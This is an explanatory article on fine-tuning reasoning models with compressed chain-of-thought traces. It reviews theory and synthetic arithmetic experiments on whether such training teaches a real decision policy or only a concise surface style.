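# Fine-tuning on compressed reasoning traces: does it generalise, or teach only a concise style?

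## What compressed traces are, and what would count as learning from them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. On hard problems, a trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and every token adds time and expense. An inexpensive way to reduce both is to train the model on traces shorter than its usual ones. This is done by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to predict example responses token by token. A compressed trace is either a trace shortened by deleting, rewriting or merging steps, or the shortest correct trace chosen from several.

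Models fine-tuned on compressed traces write less, and they often lose little accuracy on problems like those in the training data. Researchers disagree about what the models learn. It may be something about reasoning, such as which steps a problem needs and when to check a result, or it may be only the style of short reasoning, which would work well enough until a problem didn't suit it.

### One problem, two traces

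*TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates compression with a school problem. Deanna is 26, Marcus is five years younger than Deanna and half as old as Leo, and the model has to find Leo's age. The ordinary trace opens with a line about going step by step, restates Deanna's age, subtracts 5 to get 21 for Marcus, infers that Leo is twice Marcus's age, and multiplies to get 42. The compressed trace starts "break down Deanna 26 Marcus five younger 26 - 5 21" and continues in the same telegraphic style to the same answer. In a longer example from the paper, about the price of some pastries, the trace shrinks from 180 tokens to 115. Its compression ratio, the compressed length divided by the original length, is 0.64, and a lower ratio means heavier compression.

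The compression of Leo's trace removed only wording and kept all the arithmetic. Heavier compression might leave only "2 × (26 − 5) = 42", and even heavier compression only "42". At some point compression changes more than style, because the model has to get from 26 to 42 without writing down the intermediate 21.

Developers want shorter traces to save time and money. A model generates text one token at a time, so waiting time grows in proportion to length, and part of the computation grows faster. Small models, which companies like because they are cheap to run, tend to write the longest traces. In *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-32B used about 23% fewer tokens than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on the same problems. Long traces also make it expensive to train one model (the student) on traces from another (the teacher), which is called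 distillation. One large teacher in *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) averaged 18,734 characters per trace on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Much of this text may also be unnecessary. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) interrupted Qwen3.5-9B's traces every 2,048 tokens, forced an answer each time, and looked for the point after which the forced answer always matched the final one. On a set of hard problems, 54% of the thinking tokens came after that point, and on a broader set, 64% did. But that point can only be found in hindsight. When Lorup stopped traces as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 9.2 points. To cut the unnecessary tokens, a model needs some rule for telling them apart from reasoning that is still going on.

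### The training objective

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard SFT loss as an average over all the training examples. For a single example it is

$$\text{loss}(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the question and *y* is the example response, which is *T* tokens long and consists of a reasoning trace followed by a final answer. The term *p* is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to the next token of the response, given the question and the response's earlier tokens. The negative logarithm turns that probability into a penalty, which is 0.69 for a token with probability 0.5 and 4.6 for one with probability 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty over the response. To train on compressed traces, a developer replaces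 the long trace with a short one and changes nothing else.

Yu and colleagues say that minimising this loss over long traces pushes a model towards real problem-solving and away from surface correlations, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. The sum gives the "21" in Leo's problem the same weight as the word "twice", and it has no term for whether the model would reach the right answer on its own. When a compressor has cut a step, the student trains on the remaining text, so it has to infer any reason for the cut from many examples of cuts.

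Yang and colleagues stress a further gap. The earlier tokens in the formula always come from the training example. If a teacher wrote the example, the student only practises continuing the teacher's good work, so it gets no practice at recovering from the mistakes it will make in use. Researchers call traces "on-policy" if they are sampled from the model being trained and "off-policy" if they come from any other source.

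In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several attempts of its own instead of copying supplied traces. A program checks each final answer, and the update makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses SFT first and reinforcement learning second, and describes the SFT stage as "static imitation". In the second stage, a correct answer earns 2 points and a high share of skipped steps earns up to 1 more, while a response loses a point for too many skips and another for being too long. A skip that ruins the answer therefore lowers the reward, whereas SFT has no such penalty. However, *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that dropping two standard ingredients of the reinforcement learning recipe and using a simple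 length cut-off reduces the whole problem to SFT on the model's own outputs, filtered for being correct and short. Much of the difference between RLVR and SFT may then lie in where the traces come from and who filters them.

### How developers make compressed traces

The lightest method deletes tokens. In TokenSkip, a small helper model scores every token for importance, and the program keeps those above a threshold. This keeps most numbers and equations and removes most words like "so" and "since". Each training example carries its compression ratio, drawn at random between 0.5 and 1.0, so that a user can later ask for a particular ratio. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this cut 40% of the tokens on school maths problems, with a performance drop of under 0.4%. Later work changes the scorer. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026), for instance, takes the importance scores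 from the model's own internal activations. Xia and colleagues say that TokenSkip trims words inside the steps without changing the number of steps. A model trained on TokenSkip traces has therefore seen no examples of leaving out a whole step.

*ChainPrune* (2026) uses the term "pseudo-conciseness" for the problem this can cause, where the token count drops but the reasoning stays as roundabout as before. It addresses the problem by sampling several reasoning paths and merging the steps that mean the same thing.

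Li and colleagues prune whole steps. They rank the steps by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about each next token as it wrote. They then replace the lowest 80% with a skip marker and ask the model to answer from what is left. On 50 problems, accuracy held up when they removed the low-entropy steps but fell when they removed steps at random. They also prove that a step's entropy is an upper limit on how much information the step adds about the answer, given all the other steps.

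Even with that limit, a predictable step can still be needed. In Leo's problem, the "21" after "26 − 5 =" is almost certain, so its entropy is close to zero, yet the next line uses it. A step can be predictable because the model can work it out again, but working it out is what the written step was for. There is also evidence against the empirical claim. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests on six models in which entropy did no better than random selection at choosing which sentences to keep. With gpt-oss-20b on competition problems, at moderate to heavy compression, random selection preserved 78–90% of the full-trace accuracy, and keeping the high-entropy sentences preserved 60–89%. This isn't an exact replication, since it cuts sentences where Li and colleagues cut paragraph-sized steps, and it leaves no marker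 in their place. But if the cuts in a training set are unrelated to which steps were dispensable, a student can hardly learn from them when a step is dispensable.

A third approach is to have another model rewrite the trace. Griot and colleagues collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two large teachers and had two other models write shorter versions that kept the essential logic. These versions were between 8.6% and 21.0% of the original length in characters, and 5.4% for one pairing on GPQA Diamond. Because the rewriting model is given the question, the full trace and the answer, it can drop every dead end. Griot and colleagues suspect that the more aggressive of their two compressors also merged several steps into one and removed intermediate results.

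Yang and colleagues have the teacher rewrite the student's own attempts, which keeps the student's approach. In a sample of 100 problems, the rewrites were 93% shorter and scored 0.81 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning to the originals, compared with 0.17 for unrelated traces. The score is decent evidence that the rewrites kept the content, but weak evidence that they kept any particular checking step.

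Merging or omitting operations changes the structure of a trace directly. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the example of isolating *x* in an equation with five other letters. The full solution moves one term or factor per line and takes four lines, while the short one takes two. They trained models to follow instructions such as "solve it in 2 steps", asked for fewer steps than the full solution has, and kept the correct answers. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) use "compression granularity" to mean the number of elementary operations in one written step. They also distinguish steps that name all the merged operations from steps that leave some out.

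The last method selects short traces without editing them. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 solutions per question from the model itself and kept the shortest correct one. Solution length varies a good deal between attempts. Among DeepSeekMath-7B's correct solutions to school problems, 8.37% were less than half the model's average length for the question. Because the selection is made separately for each question, hard questions keep their longer traces. The data are also on-policy, and the text still contains any checks the model made in that attempt. However, each further cut in length takes exponentially more samples, and the shortest correct attempt may be one where the model skipped a check and was right by luck.

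### Surface imitation and decision policy

The worry that a student model copies style without substance predates reasoning models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. The models learned to sound confident and well organised, and crowdworkers rated about 70% of their answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, they improved little or not at all, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

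The 2023 findings apply only partly today. Those students were weak by present standards, trained mostly on chat, and chiefly lacked factual knowledge, which learning a style cannot supply. A procedure such as going back to check a sum might pass from teacher to student more easily than a stock of facts. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that stronger models picked up such habits from long traces of a toy arithmetic game and used them in other subjects, while weaker models copied the long-windedness. The 2023 lesson about measurement applies more fully. Crowdworkers judged the students on tasks where imitation and competence look the same, and accuracy on familiar problems can also fail to distinguish them.

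One hypothesis is that fine-tuning on compressed traces teaches a decision policy, the rule by which a model chooses its next move in reasoning, such as writing a step, skipping it, checking, backtracking or stopping. The other is that it teaches only surface imitation, which means reproducing the length, wording and format of the training traces without the decision policy that made them work. Both hypotheses predict short traces and right answers on problems like the training problems, but their predictions differ on other problems.

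| Test | If the student learned surface imitation | If the student learned a decision policy |
|---|---|---|
| Problems longer, harder or more foreign than the training data | Traces keep their trained length and form; accuracy falls well below that of a student trained on full traces | Traces grow where the work grows; accuracy stays close to that of a student trained on full traces |
| Easy and hard problems side by side | Length follows cues such as topic or phrasing and levels off at the training maximum | Length follows the steps needed, beyond the training range as well |
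| A mistake in the trace so far | The model carries the wrong value forward | The model notices, goes back and repairs it |
| A problem in which a usually skipped step has to stand alone | The model skips it anyway, or breaks down | The model writes the step out |

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of the left-hand column in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*. They trained small models from scratch to transform four-letter strings, then tested them on other lengths. The models added or dropped letters to bring their reasoning back to the length they had trained on, and failed even on strings of three and five letters. The traces were not compressed, and a model trained only on letter puzzles has little other knowledge to use, but the result illustrates the kind of failure to look for.

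Length that adapts to difficulty is weaker evidence of a decision policy than it first appears. Munkhbat and colleagues found that their trained models wrote more on complex questions and less on simple ones. But their training data already paired harder questions with longer traces, so a student could simply learn that certain kinds of question get long answers. A stronger test would use problems that need traces longer than any in the training set. A long trace is also not by itself a sign of competence, as the weaker models of Ren and colleagues show.

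The ability to write out a skipped step is also easy to test in the wrong way. Xia and colleagues gave the compressed trace for Leo's problem to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which turned it back into full sentences. The model added equations, such as M = D − 5, that were not in the original trace, so it was probably solving the problem again with the short trace as notes. Testing the hypothesis requires a student model that, halfway through solving a problem itself, reaches a step it has learned to skip but cannot skip this time. Synthetic arithmetic makes this possible. If every training trace handles operations two at a time, a problem with an odd number of operations forces the student to do one of them separately.

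These tests need to compare the student with the model before fine-tuning, and ideally also with a copy trained on the full traces. Munkhbat and colleagues think that the original model can already reason briefly and that fine-tuning brings this ability out. If so, a student could pass every test in the table because its base model already had a good decision policy, while the compressed traces taught it only a new default length. The tests also need a generous token cap, the maximum output length allowed. Answers cut off by the cap usually count as wrong, so a tight cap favours whichever model writes less. The result could also be mixed, since a student might learn a sound rule for when to stop but no rule for when to go back.

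### Four kinds of unfamiliar problem

Papers call a test out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training data, and the word covers tests with little in common.

Length is the easiest difference between training and test problems to control. Matsutani and colleagues train on chains of 8, 16 or 24 arithmetic operations and test on chains of up to 104. Liu and colleagues train on sums of numbers with at most three digits, and their hardest addition test has two numbers of four to seven digits. But longer problems can differ in other ways too. Liu and colleagues' longer algebra problems also contain symbols that were not in the training data, so a failure on them could come from the length or the new symbols.

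Harder problems often have longer solutions, but difficulty and length are different. A chain of 100 small sums is long, though no single step is hard, while a competition problem may depend on one idea that is very hard to guess. Lorup trains on school and standard benchmark questions and includes recent competition mathematics in its tests, so the difficulty changes but the subject stays familiar.

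A shift in prompt format changes only how the problem is presented. Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question and found that insertions hurt performance the most. Such edits should have little effect on a model with a real decision policy, as long as the question still makes sense.

With a shift in subject, the student trains on one field and is tested on another. Ren and colleagues train on mathematics alone and test on programming, graduate-level science and general knowledge. This may be the most demanding shift for knowledge, but it can be a fairly easy test of compression. A multiple-choice science question may need a trace no longer than the ones the student trained on, so a model with only a fixed habit of brevity could still answer it correctly.

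## Theory: what can be learned from shortened demonstrations

Several mathematical results suggest that compressed traces alone cannot teach a good decision policy. The results rest on quite different assumptions, and some apply to compressed traces less directly than they first seem to.

### When the data hide some valid traces

Most problems have many valid traces. One may go straight to the answer, another may add a check, and a third may take a wrong turn and backtrack. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out what a student can learn when the demonstrations include only some of these traces.

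Write *p\**(*y* | *x*) for the true probability of trace *y* on question *x*, and *s*(*x*) for the total probability of the traces that the demonstrations reveal. The student then sees each visible trace with probability

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{s(x)}$$

and never sees the others. Now compare two possible worlds. In one, the true distribution is *p\** and someone has filtered it. In the other, the true distribution is *q* and nobody has filtered anything. The theorem has three parts:

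- Both worlds produce exactly the same training data.
- The trace probabilities in the two worlds differ by a total of 2(1 − *s*(*x*)), averaged over the questions.
- If a behaviour occurs only in the hidden traces, the training data cannot show whether it is part of valid reasoning.

This follows because filtering *p\** gives *q*, and the second world starts with *q*, so both worlds produce the same data. More data doesn't help tell them apart. Filtering also raises the total probability of the visible traces from *s* to 1, a change of 1 − *s*, and removes all the probability of the hidden ones, also 1 − *s*.

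Suppose a developer throws out every trace that backtracks, and a hard problem has these valid traces:

| Valid trace | True probability | Share of the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the answer | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Straight to the answer, then a check | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Wrong turn, then backtracking | 0.6 | 0 |

Here *s* is 0.4, and the differences between the columns add up to 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.6 = 1.2, as the formula predicts. Even a million demonstrations would give the student no evidence about whether good solvers of this problem backtrack most of the time or never.

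The theorem assumes that the developer filters traces without altering them, which roughly fits the selection of short traces. Rewriting traces with a model breaks this assumption, because it turns a backtracking trace into a straight one. In the example, 90% of the rewritten traces would go straight to the answer without a check. An unedited dataset would look the same if solvers really went straight to the answer 90% of the time, so the data would still be ambiguous.

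However, the theorem measures differences between traces, not differences in accuracy. A student that always takes the right path loses no accuracy by never backtracking. The theorem also isn't specific to compression. Kong and colleagues have in mind ordinary SFT with one standard solution per problem, which also omits many valid traces. Compression differs in that it omits the same kinds of trace every time.

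Kong and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on traces that apply string functions one after another. The prompts name the functions but never define them. The model scored 83% on three-step combinations from its training data and 22% on new combinations of the same functions. Reinforcement learning afterwards raised these scores to 98% and 55%. This fits their view that SFT leaves skills tied to the contexts in which they appeared, but it is only indirect evidence about compression. The experiment withheld combinations of functions from training, not alternative traces for the same problem. The model also could not have learned from pretraining what an arbitrarily named function does, whereas it could have learned self-correction there, since ordinary text is full of people correcting themselves.

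### Why merged steps are hard to learn

A different problem arises when a compressor removes an intermediate result that later steps use. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the Li group that prunes steps by entropy) analyses this with the parity problem. The input is a string of +1s and −1s, and the answer is the product of the values at certain positions. The learner has to find out from examples which positions matter.

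With written steps, the model multiplies the relevant values in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on, so each written value depends on only two earlier ones. If the trace skips the first round, each value in the next round depends on four inputs, and knowing three of them reveals nothing about the product of all four. Li, Li and colleagues call this an order-4 interaction. An order-*r* interaction involves *r* inputs that are informative only together.

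Their theorem concerns the gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust the model's attention to each input. For a relevant input in an order-*r* interaction, the signal shrinks like *m*^(−*r*), where *m* is the number of tokens in the context. The noise shrinks roughly like 1/(*m*√*n*), where *n* is the number of training examples. For the signal to exceed the noise, *n* has to grow like

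$$m^{2(r-1)}$$

For a context of 20 tokens, this is 400 examples for an order-2 interaction and 64 million for an order-4 interaction, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

The same formula also gives a reason to compress traces somewhat. If a compressor cuts the context from 40 tokens to 20 and every step still depends on two earlier values, the number of examples needed falls from 1,600 to 400. Deleting filler words could therefore make the remaining steps easier to learn. TokenSkip's compressed trace for Leo's age is harmless in this way because it keeps the 21. The barrier also doesn't apply to steps that contribute nothing to the answer, and Li and colleagues report in their work on entropy that long traces contain many such steps.

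The assumptions are narrow. The model has one layer and one attention head, its feed-forward function is fixed and designed for parity, and its attention starts out spread evenly over the input. The data requirement comes from comparing signal with noise under those conditions, so it does not apply to every learner. A real model has dozens of layers and could compute the missing products in an early layer, then combine them in a later one. Parity is also an extreme case, because partial information is useless. Li, Li and colleagues contrast it with getting from "Louvre" to "Europe", an association a model can learn directly, without the intermediate steps.

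Their experiments also replace written steps with latent tokens, vectors that stand in for the missing text, instead of shortening the text. In the simplest version, the vector is the same for every problem. It therefore carries no information about the specific problem, so using it is similar to deleting the steps. On 16-bit parity, hiding more steps this way raised the training needed for perfect accuracy to 314,000 updates. With an extra training signal that tied each vector to the step it replaced, the model never needed more than 33,400. So the model did learn the merged computation without the extra signal, but it needed about nine times as many updates.

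The second experiment uses logic puzzles written as short stories, with three to ten reasoning steps. Qwen3-4B scored 100% with all the steps written out, 77.9% when simple latent tokens replaced them, and 95.0% with the tied tokens. If the interaction order grows with depth, as the theory supposes, accuracy with the simple tokens should fall sharply on deeper puzzles. But it fell only from 79.1% at three steps to 74.0% at ten, and for Qwen3-8B it hardly changed (77.7% and 78.5%). One possible reason is that the training set had four times as many ten-step puzzles as three-step ones. Another is that the puzzles have shortcuts. In the sample that Li, Li and colleagues print, the answer is true only if at least one of two conditions holds, and each condition requires a medical finding to contradict itself. The answer is therefore false whatever the lab reports contain, and a model could work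 it out from three of the rules.

There are also limits on how short a trace can be, however well the student learns. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) uses an abstract model of how much information a language model can carry forward. It proves that for three tasks, including deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input. If the abstraction is accurate, a student that has learned a fixed maximum trace length will fail on large enough inputs for these tasks.

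Written steps may also help models reuse skills. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* argues from theory that training on explicit steps lets models combine simple skills to solve more complex problems. A student trained only on demonstrations that merge two operations into one step gets no practice at either operation alone.

### How errors compound

A student trained on a teacher's traces may never practise recovering from its own mistakes. This worry comes from imitation learning, the study of how to train a program on an expert's behaviour. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that a learner's own actions affect which situations it meets next. One of their test cases was a racing game. If the expert always stays on the road, the learner never sees what to do at the edge, and it will end up there after a few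 small errors.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result. Suppose a task has *T* steps, with a loss of at most 1 per step, and the learner errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would meet. The learner's expected total loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε. The first mistake could happen at any of the *T* steps, with probability at most ε at each, and after it the learner may get up to *T* steps wrong.

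If a learner has a 0.1% chance of error at each step and never recovers from a mistake, it gets about 5 steps wrong on average in a 100-step task and about 368 in a 1,000-step task. If it recovered instantly, the averages would be 0.1 and 1. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen that is close to SFT. A model learns to predict each output in a sequence from the correct previous output. When it has to use its own previous outputs instead, the number of mistakes grows quadratically with the sequence's length, as long as the error rate is small.

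The final answer is usually what matters in reasoning, and shorter traces have fewer steps that can spoil it. Suppose that each step goes wrong 0.1% of the time and that any unrepaired mistake ruins the answer. A model that writes 1,000 steps and never repairs a mistake succeeds 37% of the time. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, it succeeds 90% of the time. A student that repairs nothing but needs only 100 steps also succeeds 90% of the time. Shorter traces can therefore make up for the loss of backtracking, provided the steps don't get harder. If each of the 100 steps merges ten operations and goes wrong 1% of the time, the student's success rate falls to 37%.

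Ross and colleagues also show when errors don't compound. If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations it gets itself into, and the expert could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most *u*, the total extra cost is at most *uT*ε. Their algorithm, DAgger, aims for this by letting the learner act, asking the expert what it would have done in each situation, and adding the answers to the training data. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, even being able to query the expert during training is no better than plain copying. But written reasoning should be far from the worst case, because a model can usually go back and redo a line. Full traces contain examples of this, which are lost when a compressor removes dead ends. Sampling traces from the student is another way to cover the situations it gets into.

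Later work makes compounding look less inevitable. The *T*²ε bound takes the error rate as given and doesn't account for how quickly the learner could reduce it. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that in Ross and Bagnell's own worst-case example, a single demonstration is enough to learn the task perfectly. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, the number of demonstrations needn't grow with the length of the task. Their result requires a cap on the total reward, which a right-or-wrong final answer provides. The learner's set of candidate models must also not be too complex and must include one that behaves exactly like the expert. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks were no harder to imitate. Their results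 for language generation were similar but less clear-cut.

Compressed traces may well violate the condition about matching the expert. A model that rewrites traces already has the answer, but to match it the student would have to pick the right approach from the question alone, and perhaps no model of its size can do that. The guarantee also covers only problems from the same distribution as the training data, so compounding error is a more serious worry on longer or harder problems than on familiar ones.

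### What pretraining may already supply

The theorem of Kong and colleagues is about what the data can establish, but a student also has whatever it learned in pretraining. Suppose an ideal Bayesian reasoner starts out 95% sure that good solvers backtrack on hard problems. If it knows about the filter, it stays 95% sure after seeing the filtered demonstrations, because they are equally likely whether or not good solvers backtrack.

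SFT instead reduces a loss, which on the hard problem in the table is lowest for a model that reproduces the demonstrations and never backtracks. A model that started with the true probabilities could lower its average loss per trace by log(1/0.4), or about 0.92, by moving all its probability onto the visible traces.

One way for the model to stop producing backtracking traces on the training problems is to stop taking wrong turns, since every such trace begins with one. Clean traces contain no wrong turns, so the loss has no term for what to do after one. The model could keep the ability to backtrack and use it on harder problems, or it could lose that ability, because the same parameters control its behaviour whether or not it has taken a wrong turn.

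Checking looks more vulnerable than repair. Models mostly check steps that seem fine, and most of those steps are correct. In compressed traces, the next step usually follows a correct one immediately, so training directly lowers the probability of a check at those points. A wrong step often looks just like a right one until the model checks it, so a student might keep its ability to repair mistakes but rarely look for any.

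A second theorem in the same paper shows why it matters whether a behaviour survives fine-tuning at all. Suppose a fine-tuned model backtracks in 2% of its attempts at a problem, and succeeds in 60% of those attempts and 30% of the others. Backtracking then appears in 3.9% of the correct attempts, so reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can amplify it. It can't do this if the model never backtracks. How much of the behaviour survives depends on the pretrained model and on how long and how hard the developer fine-tunes it, and none of these theorems includes those factors.

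## Synthetic tasks where every reasoning step is known

Ordinary maths problems are poorly suited to testing whether a student can still write out a step it has learned to skip, because nobody knows exactly which steps a problem needs. Matsutani and colleagues avoid this problem by generating chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications with a program. They therefore know every intermediate value and can control how many operations each line of a trace contains.

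### One chain, three kinds of trace

Each problem in their dataset is a shuffled list of sentences such as "The number of boots equals the number of chairs times 2", followed by a question about one item. One item has a starting value, and the rest of the chain follows from it one operation at a time. The list also contains irrelevant items, so the model has to find the chain as well as compute it. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means dividing each result by 23 and keeping the remainder. This keeps the numbers small however long the chain gets, and means a random guess is right about 4.3% of the time.

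Take a chain that starts at 7, adds 5, multiplies by 3 and subtracts 4. The values are 12, then 13 (because 36 leaves a remainder of 13), then 9. The training traces come in three formats:

- An explicit trace performs one operation per line: 7 + 5 = 12, then 12 × 3 = 13, then 13 − 4 = 9.
- A composed trace names every operation but merges several into one line. At granularity 2, the first line is (7 + 5) × 3 = 13, and the 12 never appears.
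- An implicit trace writes only the last operation of each group. At granularity 2, the first line is 12 × 3 = 13, so the model has to work out the 12 silently before writing it.

After either compressed first line, one operation is left over. A model trained only on pairs of operations has no training example of a line that applies a single operation to the previous line's result. In the composed format, "13 − 4 = 9" is a new kind of line. In the implicit format it looks familiar, but every training line began with a number obtained by applying one operation to the previous result, while this line has to begin with the previous result itself.

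Matsutani and colleagues fine-tuned eight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The training chains have 8, 16 or 24 operations, and the main test chains have 32 to 104, in multiples of eight. All of these lengths divide evenly into groups of two or four.

### Longer chains

A student that had copied only the length of its training traces would stop too early on the longer chains. The students did much better than that. The table gives the accuracy of two 3-billion-parameter models, averaged over five sampled runs:

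| Model | Trace format | 32 operations | 64 operations | 96 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Explicit | 99.8% | 96.6% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Composed | 99.9% | 97.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Implicit | 99.9% | 97.6% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Explicit | 100.0% | 99.6% | 79.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Composed | 100.0% | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Implicit | 99.0% | 96.5% | 81.6% |

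Matsutani and colleagues report these numbers as a check on sampling noise and don't state the granularity. If it was 2 operations per line, the longest training trace had about 12 lines of calculation, and a chain of 96 operations needs about 48. The models continued to the end of the chain, which counts against the simplest version of surface imitation. But deciding when to stop is fairly simple here, since the model only has to stop when it reaches the item in the question.

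The table also shows that, at 96 operations, shorter traces make up for harder steps in Llama but not in Qwen. If any wrong line ruins the answer and lines go wrong independently, Llama's accuracy implies an error rate of 0.24% per explicit line and 0.21% per composed line. Merging two operations therefore halved the number of lines without raising the error rate per line. For Qwen the rates are 0.06% and 0.17%, so the composed trace is more likely to contain an error despite having half as many lines. These rates are only averages, because Llama's explicit accuracy falls far too steeply between 64 and 96 operations for a constant error rate.

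### How much data compressed traces need

At every model size, larger groups needed more training to reach the same accuracy. Matsutani and colleagues trained the models on up to 768,000 problems, using each problem once, and compared the models after 6,000, 48,000, 192,000 and 768,000. The direction of the effect fits the theory of Li, Li and colleagues, in which merging steps makes each one harder to learn, but the experiment doesn't test their formula. Part of the effect may also come from larger groups giving the student fewer lines to learn from. A 24-operation problem has 24 lines of worked arithmetic in the explicit format but only six at granularity 4. Comparing the formats at an equal number of lines would show how much of the extra data is needed because the lines are harder.

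In that experiment, models that trained longer also saw more new problems. To separate these effects, Matsutani and colleagues trained the two 3-billion-parameter models in three ways: on 384,000 problems once, on 6,000 problems 64 times, and on 6,000 problems once. The first two use the same amount of computation. Training on new problems outperformed repetition by a larger relative margin for the compressed formats than for the explicit one.

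Training on the 6,000 problems 64 times instead of once improved the models trained on composed traces but made those trained on implicit traces worse. The damage grew with the length of the test chain. Accuracy could stay high on chains of the trained lengths, so a developer who tested only those lengths could miss the problem. Matsutani and colleagues suspect memorisation. A composed line shows which operations lead from one value to the next, whereas an implicit line leaves the student to infer some of them, and after 64 passes the student can remember what comes next instead.

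Matsutani and colleagues also tried a more realistic dataset. They took 5,586 of the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems with written solutions, and had Qwen3.5-Flash rewrite the solutions at a third to a sixth of their length. For the composed version, they told the model to merge neighbouring steps and keep the main derivation visible. For the implicit version, they told it to leave routine algebra unstated and keep only the set-up, the decisive steps and the answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on each version for two passes, testing it on school and competition problems after half a pass, one pass and two. They conclude that the compressed versions again need more training data than the originals.

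This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic. The "explicit" traces here are ordinary written solutions, which already skip steps and contain few dead ends, so we can learn little from the comparison about compressing a reasoning model's long exploratory traces. The two rewriting instructions also overlap a lot. Competition problems have no counterpart to the leftover operation, so the experiment can't show whether the student would write out a skipped step when it had to.

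The order of the steps also matters. In a separate experiment, the models were trained on chains of 8 and 16 operations and tested on chains of 32, 64 and 128. They generalised to the longer chains when the traces worked forwards from the starting value or backwards from the question, although the backward traces needed more data. They did not generalise when the traces split the chain into parts, solved each part and then combined the results. In the first two formats, a longer chain needs only more lines, but in the third it also needs more levels of combining than the model saw in training. A compressor that reorganises a solution into sub-results could therefore make it harder for a model to generalise to longer problems, even if every step is correct.

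### The leftover operation

The most direct test of a decision policy uses chains with an odd number of operations. Matsutani and colleagues trained the two 3-billion-parameter models on 384,000 problems at granularity 2 and tested them on every chain length from 25 to 104. Both the composed and the implicit students solved chains with an even number of operations but stayed near chance on those with an odd number. They conclude that SFT cannot break reasoning into steps smaller than those in the training data.

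The students couldn't handle a remainder, even though subtracting 4 from 13 is easier than what they do successfully on every other line. Both models could surely do such a sum before fine-tuning. The unfamiliar number of operations, 25, doesn't alone explain the failure, because most of the even lengths in the test, such as 26 and 28, were not multiples of eight and so were just as new.

But the result doesn't rule out that SFT on compressed traces can teach the right rule. Every training chain divided evenly into pairs, so the data fitted "always do two operations" as well as "do two operations, and one if only one is left". This is a clear example of the ambiguity in Kong and colleagues' theorem. Real compressed traces would rarely be so uniform. TokenSkip varies the compression ratio at random, and selecting the shortest correct sample leaves steps of many sizes. Varied data can also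 help SFT in other ways. Yu and colleagues cite work in which varied prompts let SFT generalise better than reinforcement learning.

A useful follow-up would add a few odd chains to the training set, each ending in a line with one operation. If making these chains 1% of the data fixed the failure, it would be worth including some exceptions when compressing traces. If the students still failed on odd chains longer than those in training, the case against SFT would be much stronger.

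The tests used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most likely next token. A student that would write a single operation in 3% of randomly sampled attempts might never do so under greedy decoding. So a score near chance shows that the student's default is wrong, but does not show whether it has lost the ability.

### What reinforcement learning repaired

Matsutani and colleagues next applied RLVR to the fine-tuned models, using chains of 9, 11, 13 and 15 operations. The models made eight attempts per problem and saw no worked examples of a single operation. Accuracy on odd-length chains of 25 to 103 operations rose substantially from near chance for both models and both compressed formats.

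This suggests that the model could still do one operation at a time to some extent after SFT, and that reinforcement learning amplified this ability. It is less clear how strongly SFT had trained the model to do operations in pairs, because the main text describes SFT on 384,000 problems before this stage, while the appendix gives 24,000. Training on the smaller set would presumably be easier to undo.

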